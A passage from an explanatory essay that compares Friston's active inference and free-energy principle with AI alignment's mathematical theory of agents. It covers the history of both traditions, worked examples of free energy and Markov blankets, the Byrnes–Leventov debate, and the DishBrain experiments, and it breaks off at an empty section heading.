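# Active inference and AI alignment's theory of agents: shared ideas, disputes and joint work

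## Two research traditions that ask what an agent is

Loosely defined, an agent is something that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. People, foxes and chess programs clearly qualify, but whether thermostats, bacteria and business firms do depends on the exact definition. Two groups of researchers have tried to define agents mathematically.

Active inference began in the 2000s as a theory of the brain proposed by Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. Alignment theorists study the mathematics of agents in order to make advanced AI safe. They are part of AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems whose aims match those of the people they serve, and they publish much of their work on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Researchers in both traditions write about beliefs, goals, boundaries and models of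 the world, but it is unclear whether they mean the same things by these words. If they do, each group may have spent years on problems that the other has partly solved.

### From a theory of the brain to a theory of things

Friston's theory is one of several in which the brain works by prediction. Jan Kulveit, an alignment theorist who has also written on active inference, explained the idea to Filan in a May 2024 podcast interview, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. In these theories, the brain constantly runs a model of the world and predicts what each receptor is about to register. Only the prediction error, the difference between the prediction and the signal, has to travel up from the senses. Cognitive scientists had long pictured perception as running in one direction, with light striking the eye and successive layers of the brain turning the signal into something more and more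 abstract.

Active inference extends this to movement. Suppose someone predicts that she will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds, but her hand is empty. She can remove the error either by dropping the prediction or by picking up the cup. Active inference researchers hold that the same equations describe both responses, and that similar brain circuitry may produce them. Kulveit's impression is that neuroscientists now largely accept the predictive account of perception but still disagree about extending it to action.

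Ramstead (2024), in *The Free Energy Principle*, traces the mathematics to a 2005 paper in which Friston proposed a theory of how the cortex responds to stimuli. From the 2010s, Friston and others recast the theory as physics. They applied it to immune systems, the growth of bodily form, evolution and the spread of information through social networks, and more recently to the design of robots and AI.

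For much of this time, newcomers had to learn the theory from research papers. Kulveit, a sympathetic reader, calls the presentation in many of them "sort of horrible". A textbook, *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston, came out in 2022. Kulveit recommends it but says only some of its chapters are easy to read. De Vries (2026) still found the literature hard for his fellow engineers to understand, and his *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* introduces the theory starting from elementary probability.

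Two organisations outside the universities also work in this tradition. VERSES is a company with an AI research laboratory in Los Angeles. Maxwell Ramstead directed the laboratory when *Applying the Free-Energy Principle to Complex Adaptive Systems* appeared, and *Active Inference and Intentional Behavior*, by Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, lists it as the address of at least four of its thirteen authors. The Active Inference Institute is a non-profit that teaches the theory. Its seventh and eighth cohorts of readers were working through the textbook when it sent out its *February 2025 Newsletter*, and it entered its sixth year with a scientific advisory board of 33 people, according to its *January 2026 Newsletter*.

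### A machine that nobody had built

Alignment's theory of agents began with a question about AI rather than the brain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, wanted to know how to give a very capable AI a goal that it would keep. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the record of a discussion with a charitable funder, describes MIRI's early plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, wanted to write up the open problems in "Friendly AI" as quickly as possible. Paul Christiano was developing a "probabilistic metamathematics" from a workshop in November 2012. This was, roughly, an attempt to let a reasoner assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradicting itself.

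A practical worry about AI safety motivated this work. Standard decision theories treat the agent as separate from the world it makes decisions about, as a chess player is separate from the board, but a real AI would be part of its world. It would run on hardware that it could damage, and it would be too small to hold a complete model of everything around it. Other agents could inspect it and predict what it would do. It might also design its own successor, and would then have to reason about reasoning like its own. MIRI's researchers came to use the term "embedded agency" for the problem of how an agent can reason about a world that contains it.

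Other programs developed alongside MIRI's. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who has split his time between the company Encultured AI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, set out to define the boundaries of living systems. Kulveit co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which works on the mathematics of systems that contain both humans and AIs.

Friston asked what must be true of existing creatures, given that they persist, while alignment theorists asked what an agent that did not yet exist would do.

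### Free energy in a world with two states

In active inference, a generative model is a probability distribution over hidden states, s, and observations, o, which an agent uses to explain and predict what it observes. De Vries builds this joint distribution, p(s,o), by multiplying a prior and a likelihood. The prior, p(s), is the probability of each state before any evidence. The likelihood, p(o|s), is the probability of each observation in each state.

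In a simple example, a rabbit's world has two states. Either a fox is near, with prior probability 0.2, or no fox is near, with probability 0.8. The rabbit hears either a rustle or silence. A nearby fox makes a rustle with probability 0.8, and the wind makes one with probability 0.2 when there is no fox. The joint probability of fox and rustle is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and that of no fox and rustle is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The total probability of a rustle, p(o), is therefore 0.32. If the rabbit hears a rustle, Bayes' rule gives each state a posterior probability (its probability given the evidence) of one half.

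The surprisal of an observation is −ln p(o), the negative of the natural logarithm of its probability. For the rustle it is −ln 0.32, or 1.14. Let q(s) stand for any belief that the rabbit might hold about the fox, sensible or not. The variational free energy of that belief is

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s,o)] = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

where E_q means the average under the probabilities in q. The second expression follows from the first because p(s,o) equals p(s|o) times p(o). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q lies from the posterior. It is zero when the two agree and positive when they differ. Free energy is therefore an upper bound on surprisal, and the two are equal only when the rabbit believes exactly what Bayes' rule tells it to believe.

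| Probability the rabbit gives to "fox near" | Divergence from the posterior | Surprisal of the rustle | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (it ignores the rustle) | 0.19 | 1.14 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 (the posterior) | 0 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 1 (it panics) | 0.69 | 1.14 | 1.83 |

Lowering F moves the rabbit's belief q towards the posterior, and the first form of the equation lets us calculate F from only q and the joint probability. This saves nothing with two hidden states, but with millions, p(o) becomes a sum too long to compute, and lowering F gets close to the right belief without it. Machine-learning engineers use the same method. As Ramstead notes, their evidence lower bound is F with a minus sign in front, so they maximize it.

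De Vries also splits the score into complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is how far the rabbit's belief has moved from its prior, here 0.22. Accuracy is the average log probability, under that belief, of what the rabbit heard, here −0.92. The difference is again 1.14. A low score means that a creature's belief accounts for the evidence without moving further from its prior than necessary.

The rabbit can't get its free energy below 1.14 by changing its beliefs, but it might by moving to a quieter field. Silence has probability 0.68 under its model, so hearing nothing would lower the limit to a surprisal of 0.39. This is the basic idea behind the theory's account of action. It also leads to a standard objection, that the rabbit could reach the same 0.39 by stopping its ears. As Eli Sennesh pointed out in a 2018 LessWrong discussion, "surprise" in Friston's usage always means surprise under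 a generative model, so a rabbit that expected noise would find silence surprising. For planning, active inference researchers also use a separate score, expected free energy, into which they build the creature's preferences.

### The principle and the theory

The free-energy principle is broader than active inference, though writers often conflate the two. The principle is a claim about anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. In Ramstead's version, anything that remains the same kind of thing while interacting with other things will look to an outside observer as if it minimized surprisal or an upper bound on it. He includes quantum states, rocks, trees and societies, so the principle applies even to things with no brain or purpose. Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive and act, together with a family of algorithms. Given an agent's generative model, a researcher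 can use these algorithms to compute what the agent would believe and do.

In *The free energy principle and the internal model principle*, slides for a talk on the study of agents, Baltieri (2023) says that researchers working on the free energy principle have to "define agency", while those working with active inference "assume agency". He describes active inference algorithms as keeping the usual set-up of reinforcement learning, in which an agent with a partial view of its environment learns from reward, but using a different cost function. Ideally, researchers would derive that function from the principle, but he thinks it "can stand without it". An engineer may therefore use the algorithms and ignore the physics, while a physicist may accept the principle but doubt that any brain runs the algorithms.

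The principle also requires stronger assumptions. Baltieri listed its requirements as of early 2021. The system must settle into a single steady-state distribution, and its variables must divide into internal ones, external ones and a blanket between them. A map must also link the most likely internal states to the most likely external ones, because otherwise the internal states would not model the external ones in any interesting way. He called one of these requirements a conjecture and pointed to possible problems with another. Friston and his colleagues have since loosened some of these conditions. According to the current LessWrong entry, newer versions drop both the steady state and the requirement that the blanket stay constant.

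Ramstead treats the free energy principle as mathematics. In his view, evidence can refute the particular models that researchers build with the principle, but not the principle itself, just as it cannot refute calculus. This defence can make the principle look trivial, a problem that sympathisers have recognised. In *The Neural Organ Explains the Mind*, the philosopher Jakob Hohwy granted that the theory may seem "either too ambitious or too trivial to be taken seriously".

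### Markov blankets and expected-utility maximizers

A Markov blanket is a set of variables which, once known, make what is inside them statistically independent of what is outside. Suppose the weather affects a thermometer, the thermometer affects the switch of a heating system, and nothing else connects them. The thermometer reads the weather correctly nine times in ten, and the switch follows the thermometer nine times in ten. If we know only that the weather is cold, the probability that the heating is on is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. In mild weather it is 0.18, so knowing the weather helps predict the switch. The thermometer is the blanket because, once we know its reading, the weather gives no further information about the switch. If the reading is "cold", the heating is on with probability 0.9 in any weather.

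A living thing also acts on the world, so its Markov blanket needs variables through which it does so. Ramstead includes sensory states, through which the world affects the creature, and active states, through which the creature affects the world. Friston uses such blankets to define the boundary between an organism and its environment. Alignment theorists have both adopted and criticized this use of blankets.

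Alignment theorists have their own standard model of an agent, the expected-utility maximizer. It assigns each outcome a fixed number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. For example, a chess player who rates a win at 1, a draw at 0.6 and a loss at 0 will take a certain draw over an even gamble between winning and losing, because the gamble averages only 0.5.

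In this picture, the maximizer's goals and beliefs are separate, so a designer could change what it wants without changing what it knows. Active inference researchers write goals as prior preferences, a probability distribution over outcomes, so goals and beliefs are both expressed as probabilities. One of the main disputes between the groups is whether this is a real difference or a change of notation.

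### First contacts, 2016 to 2025

Friston's theory drew almost no attention when it first appeared in alignment writing. On 24 December 2016, an account named IAFF-User-177 posted a link to an *Introduction to the Free-Energy Theory of Mind*, and two days later it posted one to a companion piece on free energy, reinforcement and utility. Both posts still have zero points and no comments.

Someone then presented the theory at MIRI itself, apparently in March 2017. The evidence is a comment the presenter left a year later on *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy* (Alexander, 2018), a post by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. The comment said that "everyone at MIRI was exactly as confused as Scott". Alexander's confusion was understandable, because he found that people seemed to mean at least four things by free energy minimization: a quantity in a method for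 approximating Bayes' rule, any attempt to approximate that rule well, a claim that all human motivation comes down to reducing uncertainty, and a formal account of how a body keeps its temperature and heart rate within the range that supports life.

He ended by asking people who worry about AI whether the principle, if right, would disprove the orthogonality thesis. That thesis, which is central to many arguments about AI risk, holds that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Most who answered said no. One reasoned that free energy can account for both a punch and a decision not to punch, and is therefore compatible with any goal. That is a fair answer, but it means accepting that the principle alone predicts very little.

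In December of the same year, Kulveit (2018) applied the theory directly to alignment in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, using it to question the view that human values can be described as maximizing utility. Little was written on the subject for the next three years. The LessWrong forum's *Free Energy Principle* page listed 52 posts by March 2026, of which only 11 date from before 2022. Another 10 appeared in 2022, 17 in 2023, 6 in 2024 and 8 in 2025.

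The surge is real, but it owes a lot to one writer. Roman Leventov wrote 13 of the 52 posts by himself, 12 of them in the two peak years, beginning in July 2022 with a link to the new textbook. He also helped edit the page's text. The later figures overstate interest in the subject too. Only two of the eight posts from 2025 mention Friston or the principle in their titles, and the rest include *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about superintelligence, and a scheme for making chemical elements out of helium. The Alignment Forum, which carries a narrower selection of technical work, listed 16 posts under the same heading. None of these counts measures how far alignment theorists' ideas reached readers of Friston.

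### Tests for one field or two

Researchers in the two traditions may form one field that publishes in two places, or two camps linked by a few people. We can test this by asking whether they study the same objects, use the same mathematics, cite each other, and agree on what would count as success. These tests can give different answers.

There is a good case that the two traditions study some of the same things. Baltieri listed questions that the free energy principle shares with alignment: what separates agents from non-agents, whether a non-agent can become an agent over time, whether parts that are not agents can compose one, and how an agent comes to have goals of its own. But two fields can share questions and still study different things. A category that includes rocks will not help someone who wants to know which machines would resist being switched off, unless it comes with an account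 of how those machines differ from rocks. Showing overlap therefore requires checking, term by term, whether "agent", "boundary" and "goal" refer to the same things in both literatures.

Shared mathematics looks like the easiest test of whether the two traditions form one field, but passing it is weak evidence. In *The free-energy principle* (2010), Friston observed that the leading theories of the brain all involve optimizing one quantity, which he identified as value ("expected reward, expected utility") or its complement, surprise. Alignment writers have since moved towards his view. The AI Alignment Forum's *Free Energy Principle* page, last edited in December 2022, distinguishes active inference from reinforcement learning and from utility-maximizing theories of decision, whereas LessWrong's current text reports a proof that active inference is formally equivalent to one formulation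 of reinforcement learning, "control as inference". However, variational free energy is widely used in machine learning, so by this test active inference researchers would also share a field with thousands of engineers who have never read Friston. A theorem that one group proved and the other needed would be stronger evidence.

Two groups can study the same thing without citing each other. Kulveit told Filan that much of what alignment writers said about language models as predictors or "simulators" was "basically the same concepts just given different names". If he is right, the groups shared a subject without knowing it. An exchange between them would also require citation in both directions, and a forum page full of posts about Friston is evidence only that alignment writers cite active inference.

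The two traditions judge success differently. Ramstead names two uses for the principle: finding the generative model that best explains how something behaves, and building or simulating agents from a given model. The first use succeeds when the model fits the observed behaviour. An alignment theorist needs results that hold for systems more capable than any yet observed, and a model that fits every known animal may or may not provide them. In the 2018 discussion, one reader who had spent days with the papers asked for a working program that solved a standard problem such as the multi-armed bandit (a choice among slot machines with unknown odds). Until he saw one, he leaned towards "the emperor has no clothes". Kulveit is more patient. He compares active inference to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists did not yet know which formulations were equivalent, and he hopes for a "physics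 of agency" because he thinks it would improve the odds of aligning AI.

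## Whether the free-energy principle tells us anything

The best-known criticism of the principle from the alignment side is *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023) by Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who writes about the brain and AI safety. Byrnes accepts the predictive account of perception, at least for the cortex and thalamus, but objects to the principle as a theory of the whole brain, including the brainstem circuit that regulates heart rate. Roman Leventov, who has written often about the principle on LessWrong, answered him point by point in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023).

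### Noether's theorem or trivia

Byrnes calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology and notes that its proponents, including Friston, agree. Being a tautology isn't much of a flaw by itself, since every proved theorem is one in the sense that it follows from its axioms. But it does mean that researchers could derive the same results from the principle's premises, which Byrnes sums up as homeostasis (keeping conditions such as temperature steady) and bodily integrity. He therefore feels free to ignore the principle unless it saves him work.

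Byrnes has yet to see a claim about the brain's algorithms that was easier to explain with the free-energy principle than without it, so he considers it trivia, the kind of theorem that never comes up unless somebody deliberately raises it. Other theorems save work, such as Noether's theorem in physics, which links each symmetry of the laws of nature to a conserved quantity. It implies, for example, that a molecule floating undisturbed in space keeps its angular momentum. A physicist could prove this without mentioning Noether, but the proof would repeat most of the steps of hers.

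His argument also helps to check inflated claims. For example, the principle can't imply that organisms explore their surroundings, because a heated box with a thermostat keeps its temperature and shape without ever exploring anything.

Leventov shares Ramstead's view that the principle is mathematics, and he quotes a 2023 paper by Ramstead and colleagues that also compares it with Noether's theorem. In their account, scientists use a principle to derive equations of motion for a class of systems, then fit those equations to a particular system and test the fit. This is a good answer to the charge that the principle is unfalsifiable, but Byrnes's test was whether it is useful. To pass that test, Leventov needs a case in which the derivation produced a useful result.

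The philosopher Daniel Williams has a related objection, which I think is stronger because a tautology is harmless until someone draws a conclusion from it.

In *Is the Brain an Organ for Free Energy Minimisation?* (2022), Williams argues that the principle's meaning shifts between two claims its defenders make. The first is that no self-organizing system could exist without minimizing free energy, and the second is that this has important implications for how the brain works. The first claim is plausible if it means only that we can redescribe any such system as minimizing free energy, but a redescription has no important implications for neuroscience. If it means that systems keep themselves in existence by minimizing free energy, it would matter a great deal to neuroscience, but it would no longer be a condition that every self-organizing system must meet to exist.

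A living rabbit, for instance, nearly always has a body temperature near 39 °C, so a temperature of 20 °C would be very surprising under any good model of rabbits. This is true however the rabbit's brain works. Biologists would have to study rabbits to find out whether some circuit in them computes free energy and lowers it. Williams argues only that the certainty of the mathematics does not carry over to the theory. The argument does not dispute the mathematics or settle whether active inference is a good theory of the brain.

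### Neurons that play Pong

As an example of the principle's usefulness, Leventov cites DishBrain, in which living neurons control the paddle in a simple version of Pong. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, used the principle to predict that neurons would learn to avoid any behaviour that brings unpredictable input, even without a reward. Williams warns about this step from a universal principle to a theory of neurons, but here it produced a prediction that could have failed.

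The team grew cortical cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip covered with electrodes. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the culture. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's height, and the pulse rate indicated its distance from the paddle. Activity in some regions of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down. After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same brief, regular burst. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of stimulation at random places and times, and the ball then restarted in a random direction.

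Each session lasted 20 minutes, and the researchers compared the first five minutes with the last fifteen. Their main measure was rally length, the average number of hits before a miss. Rally length rose significantly in both mouse and human cultures. In the last fifteen minutes, both had longer rallies than all the controls, including chips without cells, resting cultures that received no information about the ball, and a simulated paddle driven by noise.

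The size of the improvement is harder to judge. For the human cells, Kagan and colleagues report a test statistic of 10.44 over 138 sessions, which means the average gain was about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the gains. If the gains followed a bell curve, the cells would have improved in about four sessions out of five. But the sessions came from only 11 cultures, so they were not independent trials. The human cells also started out worse than the empty chips, so part of their gain only made up that difference.

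A commenter on Leventov's post doubted that the cultures had learned much, because the average rally seemed to be about one hit long and the paddle seemed to cover almost half the screen. The commenter's arithmetic is right, since a paddle that hits half the time by luck averages one hit before each miss. The controls resolve part of this doubt because they show how well luck does on the same screen, but the improvement is still not large. Leventov replied that he had only skimmed the paper beyond its abstract and had deferred to its results.

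A second experiment tested the explanation more directly. Some cultures received the usual feedback, some received silence after a miss, and some played a game in which the ball bounced back after a miss and play continued. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved significantly over time, although those that received silence ended up performing better than those whose ball bounced back. Kagan and colleagues attribute the effect of silence to the ball still restarting in a random direction, which made a miss less predictable than a hit.

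The researchers' recordings complicate this explanation. They used the entropy of the neurons' firing, a measure of how varied it is, as a stand-in for average surprise. Entropy rose higher after silence than after random stimulation, yet the cultures learned less from silence. The paper calls the results supportive but "not conclusive".

Leventov argued in the comments that the only ways to explain DishBrain are to simulate every neuron or to use active inference or a form of reinforcement learning, with nothing in between. The DishBrain paper suggests an intermediate explanation, in which regular stimulation may stabilize the connections that were active before a hit, while random stimulation disrupts those that were active before a miss. This would tend to improve the culture's play, and we can understand why without mentioning free energy. Kagan and colleagues regard this as a possible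 mechanism behind the free-energy account, but Byrnes could fairly count it as another case where the simpler description is enough.

Later work also shows that even a simple material can improve at a game like Pong. In *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024) connected a slab of polyacrylamide gel to a similar game. Electric fields marked the ball's position, ions in the gel drifted in response, and software put the paddle where it estimated the current was highest. Over 21 runs, the average rally rose from 4.3 hits to a peak of 5.1. The gel did not improve significantly when the researchers scrambled or cut off the information about the ball's position. The gel has no neurons, and the free energy its ions minimize is the kind used in chemistry, which concerns electrical and chemical energy. The results are not equivalent to DishBrain's,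 because the gel's wiring made its task easier than the one the cultures faced. Still, Leventov had described DishBrain as "rather advanced agentic behaviour", and the gel makes it hard to infer that from a rising score.

The DishBrain group has since compared its cultures with three deep reinforcement learning algorithms. In *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency*, Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues (2024) gave each algorithm 70 rallies, about as many as a culture plays in one session, and the cultures improved more. All three algorithms learned the game when given 11,000 rallies, so the result concerns how much can be learned from little experience. It doesn't show that the cultures were using active inference, and the comparison left out model-based algorithms, which usually need less experience.

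Most of the public argument was about the word "sentience", which the original paper had defined as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Thirty researchers signed Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues' *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), which describes a "widespread negative reaction" among scientists. In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023), Kagan, Razi and colleagues admitted that they had left out some earlier work but defended the word as a technical term, like "surprise" and "belief" in Friston's theory. The dispute does not affect the data, but it shows how easily a technical definition can make a modest result sound remarkable.

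### Bacteria, thermostats and lizards

Byrnes's second argument is that the principle applies equally to bacteria and human brains, so it is an unlikely starting point for understanding human brains. He wants to know how curiosity works, or what signals one part of the brain sends to another, and bacteria have nothing much like either. Leventov replies that the principle is a general framework, valuable because it gives researchers a common vocabulary. He thinks alignment theorists need one because they don't know whether the first human-level AI will be a reinforcement learner, a language-model-like system or a swarm.

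A very general theory can still be useful if it rules things out. Thermodynamics, like the free-energy principle, applies to both bacteria and brains, and it rules out an engine that turns all its heat into work. Leventov gives no comparable example of something the free-energy principle rules out for an AI of unknown design. Byrnes's argument therefore counts against using the principle as a guide to particular brains or machines, but it doesn't show that a general theory of agents is impossible.

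The third argument is about thermostats. An engineer sees a thermostat and heater as a feedback loop in which the heater comes on when the room gets too cold. In active inference terms, the system "predicts" a constant temperature and acts to make the prediction come true. To compare the two descriptions, Byrnes asks readers what happens if the thermostat is a bit sticky, if the heater can turn on only once an hour, or if two thermostats control one heater through an AND gate or an OR gate.

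Suppose two thermostats are in the same room, one set to 18 °C and the other to 20 °C. With an AND gate, the heater runs only when both call for heat, which happens below 18 °C, so the room settles near 18 °C. With an OR gate, the heater runs when either does, so the room settles near 20 °C. The other cases are just as easy to work out. A sticky thermostat lets the temperature swing more widely, and a heater limited to one start an hour lets the room cool until the next start is allowed.

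Suppose we describe the two thermostats as predicting 18 °C and 20 °C. A natural way to combine two preferences is to write each prediction as a bell curve of the same width and multiply them. The result peaks at 19 °C, which is wrong for both circuits. A careful modeller could get the right answer by assigning the whole system a prediction of 18 °C or 20 °C, but would first have to work out what the gate does, which already answers the question.

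Leventov answers that control theory suits systems that people design, but becomes "very incomplete" for brains, which grow, and neural networks, which are trained. That may be true, but it doesn't show that active inference does better on those systems. The quiz shows that active inference is a clumsy way to think about simple controllers, but not that the description is false. It also has little bearing on the algorithms, since simple controllers such as thermostats don't need them.

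Byrnes's fourth argument extends this to reinforcement learning. He imagines a lizard that moves to warm places when cold and to cool places when hot, and supposes that its brain runs a reinforcement learning algorithm with temperature as the reward. He sees no benefit in saying that the lizard predicts a constant body temperature. Leventov objects that Byrnes has assumed which algorithm the lizard runs. He says scientists should find out which one predicts its behaviour better. He adds that active inference is the more general theory. When observations carry no random noise and the agent's internal states follow their most likely path exactly, active inference reduces to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent seeks reward while keeping its actions as varied as possible.

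This is Leventov's best reply, but it only establishes that the theories agree in a special case, where no observation of the lizard could favour one over the other. Their predictions can differ when observations are ambiguous, because expected free energy includes a penalty for ambiguity. If two rocks were equally warm on average, but the lizard's skin gave a reliable reading on one and an erratic reading on the other, an active inference lizard would prefer the rock with the reliable reading. A lizard that simply maximized average temperature would have no preference. An experiment like this would test active inference as an algorithm, whatever one thinks of the free-energy principle.

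### What counts as a prediction

Byrnes also complains that writers on the principle blur explicit and implicit prediction. A weather-forecasting computer predicts explicitly, by producing a signal now that is meant to match a different signal later. A thermostat predicts the room's temperature only implicitly, in that it tends to keep the temperature constant. Byrnes argues that if both count as prediction, the word loses its meaning, and we may overlook what is special about the cortex, which can build complex models and use them to plan ahead.

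Leventov says that Byrnes never defines the two terms, which is not quite fair, since Byrnes does explain what he means by ordinary prediction. Leventov then suggests that the distinction may be the philosophical dispute between representationalism, which holds that minds contain internal stand-ins for the world, and enactivism, which locates knowledge in what an organism does. He cites several papers on the dispute but admits that he "scarcely" understands them and has no opinion. Byrnes's argument is stronger, because a system that can consult a model of the world may do things it has never done before, and anyone worried about advanced AI needs to know which systems can consult one. His criticism applies more to the free-energy principle, which covers both kinds of system, than to active inference algorithms, which compute forecasts from an explicit model.

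Byrnes's sixth argument, made in one sentence, is that the literature sometimes fails to separate what an animal learns during its life from what its ancestors evolved. The difference matters because a mammal doesn't learn its preferred body temperature the way it learns where to find water, although a modeller can write both as prior probabilities. Leventov replies that good work on evolutionary learning under the principle only began to appear in 2022, which largely concedes the point. But the confusion is a fault in the writing, and neither the principle nor the algorithms depend on it. Byrnes's last two arguments, that perceiving and acting need different algorithms and that people can want things they don't expect, are about goals.

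### Inspired by the principle

Leventov's own criticism is more fundamental than some of Byrnes's. In the recent version of the principle, a system's internal states encode beliefs about what is happening outside it over the same period. An agent that plans also needs beliefs about the future, including prior preferences, and a reason to choose plans with low expected free energy. Leventov is unconvinced by how a 2022 paper by Friston and colleagues gets from the first to the second. He tentatively concludes that the principle is not a theory of agency, and that active inference is a theory of agency "merely inspired by" it.

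If he is right, the charge of tautology doesn't apply to active inference, because its account of preferences and planning consists of extra assumptions that could be false. But the principle also no longer supports active inference, which becomes one of several proposals about how agents choose and has to be judged against reinforcement learning on the evidence.

Leventov even calls active inference "doomed" as a general theory of agency, though he expects it to remain useful, as Newtonian mechanics has. He argues that active inference gives an agent one coherent probability distribution over everything it has beliefs about, and that most real agents can't combine their beliefs in that way. Suppose a person answers only two of three yes-or-no questions at a time and, whichever two they are, always gives opposite answers. No single distribution over all three answers can reproduce this, because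 at least two of any three yes-or-no answers must match.

"Doomed" seems too strong. A modeller can restore a single distribution by adding a variable for which pair of questions was asked, though this makes the model larger. Leventov himself links the problem to limits on memory, time and energy, which constrain how large a model any real agent can hold. The problem doesn't favour alignment theory's expected-utility maximizer either, since that also needs one coherent set of probabilities.

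## Markov blankets as the edges of organisms in active inference

The free-energy principle covers anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, so its defenders need a mathematical definition of where a thing ends. They use the Markov blanket, which began in statistics as a way to reduce computation. Since about 2012, Friston and his colleagues have used it to define what a thing is. Much of the technical criticism of the principle concerns whether a Markov blanket can define that.

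### A shortcut in statistics

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 for use with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. The blanket of a variable contains its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children, and its children's other parents.

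The knee-jerk reflex, an example from *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, shows why a variable's Markov blanket includes the other parents of its children. The spinal nerve cells that make the leg kick may fire because a doctor's hammer hit the knee or because the patient's brain sent a command. Normally, knowing whether the hammer fell doesn't help us infer whether the brain sent a command. But if we know that the cells fired and that no hammer fell, we can infer that the patient meant to kick. The hammer is therefore part of the blanket around the patient's command.

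Bruineberg and colleagues draw a larger network with 18 hidden variables. To estimate one of them, a statistician would otherwise have to average over the other 17, but that variable's Markov blanket contains only six of them, so she can ignore the remaining eleven. Statisticians who do this calculation don't take the six variables to be a physical boundary around the one they are estimating.

### Four kinds of state

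Friston used blankets differently in a 2013 paper, *Life as we know it*, which simulates a primordial soup. Particles drift through a thick fluid, pushing and pulling on each other at short range, and settle into a blob. Friston made a table of which particles affected which electrochemically and took the eight most densely connected as the inside of a would-be organism. He then traced their parents, children and children's other parents to find the blanket. In the pictures, the blanket particles surround the inner ones like a cell membrane.

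Friston split the blanket into sensory and active states, which sit between the internal and external states. Influence runs in a loop from external to sensory to internal to active states, then back to external ones. Internal states can't directly affect sensory states, external states can't directly affect active states, and internal and external states can't directly affect each other. For a bacterium, he treats the cell's surface as sensory and the filaments beneath it as active.

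These rules about which states affect which make up what we can call the coupling condition. Friston also needs an independence condition, which is Pearl's requirement applied to the long-run probabilities of the states:

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

Here μ stands for the internal states, η for the external ones, and b for the sensory and active states together, all taken at the same moment.

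### From a boundary to a belief

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, get from this division to inference in two moves. They start with a system that random noise keeps disturbing but that has reached a steady state, so each configuration x has a fixed long-run probability p(x). Apart from the noise, its motion is

f(x) = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ(x), where ℑ(x) = −ln p(x)

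The quantity ℑ is surprisal, and ∇ℑ points in the direction in which surprisal rises fastest. The system is like a marble in a bowl, where height represents surprisal and likely configurations are at the bottom. The Γ term rolls the marble downhill, while the noise knocks it back up. The Q term, called solenoidal flow, carries it around the bowl at a constant height. If certain parts of Q are zero, the motion of the internal and active states depends only on the internal and blanket states, and the downhill part of that motion lowers their surprisal.

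The second step interprets the internal states as beliefs about the outside. Suppose a bacterium's blanket includes receptors that catch sugar. Each receptor state corresponds to an average level of some protein inside the cell and a probability distribution over the amount of sugar outside. If different receptor states have different average protein levels, we can pair each level with a distribution over sugar and read the level as the cell's belief about sugar. When that belief is exact, free energy equals surprisal, so average motion that lowers one also lowers the other. Friston and colleagues conclude that the inside can be read as performing Bayesian inference about the outside, a reading that does not require the cell to compute anything.

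### Blankets on the map and in the world

Bruineberg, Baltieri and colleagues object that active inference researchers use the term "Markov blanket" for two different things. One is a "Pearl blanket", which is a feature of a scientist's model. The other is a "Friston blanket", which is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. The good reasons statisticians have for trusting Pearl blankets don't carry over to Friston blankets.

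The soup shows the difference. Friston left the Newtonian forces between the particles out of his table and decided in advance how many particles would count as internal. Other choices could have put the edge elsewhere. The reflex is a harder case, because if the patient's command is an internal state, Pearl's rule makes the doctor's hammer part of the patient's boundary. A modeller can avoid this by choosing different variables, but she then relies on what she already knows about where the patient ends. Bruineberg and colleagues therefore argue that researchers must choose. They can keep blankets as tools and draw no conclusions about what organisms are, or they can add assumptions about reality and admit that their conclusions depend on those assumptions.

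Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that the charge of confusing map and territory is itself a fallacy. They distinguish the scientist's model of an organism from the organism's own internal states, which track its surroundings, and call the free energy principle a map of the part of the territory that behaves like a map. They also argue that the principle is equivalent to constrained maximum entropy, the rule of choosing the probability distribution that fits the known constraints and assumes the least beyond them. They say this equivalence makes the principle the best way to model organisms, if organisms model their surroundings well.

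The first part of the reply is right about thermometers, for instance. A meteorologist can model a thermometer without confusing it with her model, and the thermometer does track the temperature. But Bruineberg and colleagues also asked how to find the edge of an organism. Ramstead and colleagues take a division into inside, blanket and outside as given because, they argue, there would be no separate thing to model without one. Their account is general partly because they require so little of a model. On one reading they endorse, anything coupled to another thing models it in a "very trivial sense". The hammer models the knee in that sense, but this doesn't help us decide whether the hammer is part of the patient.

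### Two conditions that come apart

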